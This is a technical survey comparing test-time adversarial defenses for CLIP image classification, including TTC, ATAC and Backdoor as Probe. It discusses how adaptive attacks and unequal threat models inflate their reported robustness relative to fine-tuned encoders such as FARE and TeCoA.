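Xing and colleagues presented test-time counterattack (TTC) in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. It relies on what they call false stability. When they added a little random noise to an attacked image, its embedding moved less than the embedding of a clean image did. TTC uses this as a warning sign:

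1. It adds random noise n of up to 4/255 to the image and measures how far the embedding moves relative to its length, τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, TTC assumes the image is clean, and CLIP classifies the noisy version.
3. If τ is below 0.2, TTC assumes an attack. It runs a few PGD steps, again within 4/255, that move the embedding as far as possible from where it started.
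4. It averages the changes from all steps, giving the last one most of the weight, and CLIP classifies the image with this average added.

The counterattack doesn't use the correct class. It only changes the image so that its embedding moves away from its current position. The idea is that the attacker's change may be easy to undo because it is tuned so finely to one wrong answer.

The threshold of 0.2 is a compromise between clean and robust accuracy. Over 16 datasets, TTC scores 59.8% on clean images and 39.2% under ten-step PGD at 1/255. Raising the threshold to 0.4 increases robust accuracy to 44.5% but reduces clean accuracy to 47.8%, because TTC then counterattacks many clean images. Even at 0.2, clean accuracy on ImageNet falls from 59.7% to 49.4%, because its clean photographs have unusually low values of τ. It falls to 34.0% when TTC takes five steps instead of two to counter attacks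 at 4/255.

Attacked images may not always show false stability. Xing and colleagues note that Hedge Defense, an earlier method for ordinary classifiers, was based on the opposite observation, that small noise disturbs attacked images more than clean ones.

### ATAC: more accurate under attack than without one

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) corrects the embedding instead of the image. It embeds five altered copies of each image, one mirrored and four rotated. Rotation tends to spoil an attack, so the embeddings of an attacked image's copies should all shift in a similar direction, back towards the true class, while those of a clean image's copies should shift in different directions. If the average cosine between the individual shifts and their mean exceeds 0.85, ATAC moves the image's embedding by seven times the mean shift. The paper's text describes this as reversing the attack, but the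 printed formula has the opposite sign.

The following table gives Su and Balogh's averages over 13 datasets, in percent, under ten-step PGD at 4/255 on ViT-B/32. R-TPT is a test-time defense that adjusts the text prompt for each image, using 64 altered copies of that image.

| Method | Kind of defense | Clean | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 62.6 | 0.1 |
| FARE | fine-tuning | 46.5 | 4.1 |
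| TeCoA | fine-tuning | 35.6 | 8.5 |
| PMG-AFT | fine-tuning | 37.9 | 9.9 |
| TTC | test-time | 58.7 | 19.7 |
| R-TPT | test-time | 60.4 | 33.1 |
| ATAC | test-time | 60.2 | 80.9 |

ATAC's 80.9% can't be its true robust accuracy, because true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and on Country211 ATAC classifies 16% of clean photographs correctly and 66% of attacked ones. Su and Balogh offer a convincing explanation. PGD uses the correct label to push the embedding away from the true class, so the direction of the push reveals that class. ATAC estimates the direction and reverses it, so it can find the right answer even for images that CLIP got wrong before the attack.

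They tested this idea on six datasets with attacks that reveal less about the label. ATAC's average accuracy was 81.4% under ordinary PGD, 54.1% when PGD stopped as soon as CLIP made an error, 37.5% when the attack did not use labels, and 35.4% when it targeted a chosen wrong class. None of these attacks was designed to counter ATAC.

At the other extreme, with a budget of 127.5/255, ATAC's average rose to 88.7%. An attacker with that budget can turn every picture into the same gray square, so no classifier's true robustness can exceed 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. ATAC scored 98% on that dataset, against an attack that was strong enough to destroy the images but was directed at a different system.

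*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds a similar distortion in another test-time defense, DefendCLIP. A correction can turn images that CLIP already misclassified into apparent successes, which inflates robust accuracy most on datasets where CLIP does poorly. The paper therefore attacks only images that the original model classifies correctly. This scoring rule is sensible, but it doesn't make the attack better suited to the defense.

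### Two different attackers in one table

Xing and colleagues state that their attacker knows the weights and gradients of the deployed model but not what the user does to the image at test time. This attacker therefore knows the whole defense for TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE, which defend only through their weights, but knows only the undefended model for TTC. Under these unequal conditions, TTC scores 39.2% at 1/255, compared with 28.8% for PMG-AFT, 26.5% for TeCoA and 20.0% for FARE.

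One way to make the test equal would be to give the fine-tuned models the same images, made to fool the original CLIP. The models would probably do much better, as LLaVA with a FARE encoder did when the attack targeted the original encoder instead of FARE's. If FARE kept most of its 51.0% clean accuracy in Xing's setting, it would rank above TTC.

The fine-tuned baselines are also weak. Xing and colleagues trained them on Tiny-ImageNet with a two-step attack, which seems to disadvantage FARE in particular. Su and Balogh reused the versions trained at 4/255.

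### What adaptive attacks leave

The other way to make the test equal is to use an adaptive attack on the whole test-time defense, including its correction. Xing and colleagues describe one for TTC in their appendix. It approximates the counterattack by a single step so that gradients can pass through it. They write that this attack may break TTC, but the supplement to the CVPR version doesn't report results for it either.

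Su and Balogh attacked both TTC and ATAC with two adaptive strategies. "Lure" lets the defense correct the image but searches for images on which the correction fails. "Avoid" tries to prevent any correction. The table gives averages over their six datasets, all at 4/255. The fine-tuned models have no entries in the last two columns because PGD already attacks their whole defense.

| Method | Clean | PGD | Lure | Avoid |
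|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 43.8 | 3.3 | – | – |
| TeCoA | 32.5 | 6.8 | – | – |
| PMG-AFT | 34.1 | 7.6 | – | – |
| TTC | 54.7 | 16.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| ATAC | 57.3 | 79.7 | 7.7 | 24.6 |

These are averages of the individual dataset results. Several differ slightly from the paper's summary row, which lists ATAC at 76.67% under PGD and 7.21% under Lure.

Su and Balogh acknowledge that both defenses lose most of their robustness. TTC falls below all three fine-tuned models, and ATAC's 72-point lead over PMG-AFT disappears. The adaptive results on each dataset are multiples of 1/240, which suggests samples of about 240 images. At that sample size, ATAC's average under Lure has a 95% interval of roughly ±1.4 points, so it can't be statistically distinguished from TeCoA's or PMG-AFT's.

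A tie at this level would still favor ATAC, because its clean accuracy is 23 points higher than PMG-AFT's. But the 7.7% is an upper bound from an attack that ATAC's developers designed, and trying both strategies on every image could only lower it. There are also better fine-tuned models than PMG-AFT, such as AGFT, which kept 25.0% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, though on a different set of datasets.

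Su and Balogh count the time needed to attack ATAC as a further advantage. Their adaptive attack takes 0.65 seconds per image, compared with about 0.15 for TTC. An attacker could still process 1,000 images in 11 minutes on one graphics card, so the added time is hardly an obstacle.

### The assumption behind the detectors

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, an ICML 2026 paper, extends this criticism to six recent test-time defenses for CLIP. It finds that their reported robustness is substantially overestimated because they fail under basic adaptive attacks. It also introduces CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), an attack strategy that evaluators can add to existing attacks and that avoids the heavy computation of full gradients through the defense. In experiments on 13 datasets, CLIP-MAD markedly reduces the robustness of diverse test-time defenses.

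According to the paper, the six defenses share a weakness. Each computes a measurement of the incoming image, assumes that clean and attacked images give different values, and uses the value to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's prediction. TTC's τ and ATAC's average cosine are two such measurements.

The assumption may hold for every attacked image the developers collected and still fail for an attacker who knows about it. Ordinary PGD does not take the measurement into account, so its images show only the values that one kind of attack produces. Many other altered images within the same budget also fool CLIP, and some of them may give values typical of clean images. The defense then does not change the prediction, and the attacker faces the original CLIP, which has almost no robustness. Moving the threshold helps only until the defense changes its predictions on too many clean images,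 as TTC did at 0.4.

Newer defenses often replace the measurement. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, a CVPR 2026 paper, argues that TTC is fragile under strong attacks because it uses an all-or-nothing threshold and relies on the corrupted image. Its defense instead uses several views of the image. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the observation that an attacked image's features become inconsistent as the image gradually loses fine detail. *TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) detects attacks by padding the image. These new measurements may be harder to manipulate, but testing this requires attacks designed for them.

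### Backdoor as Probe

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), published after CLIP-MAD, presents such a defense and includes an adaptive test. A backdoor is normally a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model, but here the defender plants one as an alarm.

Wang and colleagues compare CLIP's internal activations on 1,000 clean images and their attacked versions, and average the differences. They then edit one layer of the image encoder so that it responds strongly to this average shift and hardly at all to clean images. If the response exceeds a threshold, as it does for about 5% of clean calibration images, the defense corrects the image in three small steps. Two steps move the embedding away from its starting point, and one moves the internal activations back towards those typical of clean images.

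On ViT-B/16, the defense averages 61.1% accuracy on clean images and 52.3% under ten-step PGD at 1/255 over 16 datasets. Without its two "escape" steps, which have the same objective as TTC's counterattack, robust accuracy falls to 22.3%.

The adaptive attack tries to raise the edited model's classification loss, with a penalty for setting off a strong alarm. Wang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet at 1/255 with ten steps and several penalty weights. Robust accuracy falls from 39.6% with no penalty to 27.2% at a weight of 0.1, then rises to 34.7% at a weight of 1. The permitted images are the same at every weight, so the rise comes from a less effective search and doesn't show that the defense is safer.

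This test goes beyond what TTC's developers reported, but it attacks only the edited model and the alarm, not the correction steps that follow. A fuller test would include those steps, average over their random starting noise and count an image as robust only if the attack fails at every penalty weight. Even the 27.2% is below FARE's 32.9% on ImageNet at the same budget with ViT-B/32, although FARE was trained on ImageNet photographs. The paper compares its defense only with other test-time methods and doesn't cite CLIP-MAD.

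Wang and colleagues also retested TTC at 4/255 with targeted APGD, a standard attack that isn't adapted to TTC's correction. Across four groups of datasets, they report average accuracies of 0.0% to 0.6% for TTC, compared with 1.2% to 14.7% under PGD. TTC can therefore fail even against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Wang and colleagues' own defense reached 8.2% to 35.3% under targeted APGD.

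### When the attacker may be unaware

Defenders reply that real attackers may not know about the defense. This is plausible when someone prepares images in advance using the public CLIP weights, without a particular system in mind. Examples include altered pictures posted online to mislead any system that collects them, and universal perturbations that anyone can download and reuse. A private correction step on a company's server could stop many of these images with little overhead.

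The assumption that an attacker doesn't know about the defense is much weaker when the defense is published and widely used, because the attacker can guess that it is there. The assumption is also weaker if the attacker can submit images and see the resulting labels. The attacker can then use trial and error against the whole system, and has a reason to look for the cause if ordinary PGD images fail. The operator of a system that people have a strong motive to deceive should plan for an attacker who knows how it works.

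A comparison should assume the same attacker for every defense. An operator who can keep a correction step secret can also keep fine-tuned weights secret. Attackers would then have to make their images with some other model, as they do against the test-time defense.

Operators can also combine the two approaches. Xing and colleagues added TTC to encoders fine-tuned at 1/255 and attacked the encoders' weights without accounting for TTC. The table gives averages over 16 datasets.

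| Encoder | Clean | Clean with TTC | PGD, 1/255 | PGD with TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 40.3 | 39.8 | 26.5 | 29.1 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3 | 41.9 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| FARE | 51.0 | 49.9 | 20.0 | 33.9 |

TTC adds only two or three points to TeCoA and PMG-AFT but almost 14 to FARE. Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly each encoder still reacts to small pixel changes. Adversarial fine-tuning suppresses those reactions, which protects the model but also limits the counterattack's effect, and FARE suppresses them less than the other two methods do.

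The combination has an advantage against an informed attacker, who must still fool an adversarially trained encoder, not the original CLIP, after avoiding the counterattack. The combined system could still be less robust than the encoder alone, because the attacker might instead provoke a counterattack that causes the error. Xing and colleagues report no adaptive test of the combination, so the gains in the table apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about TTC.
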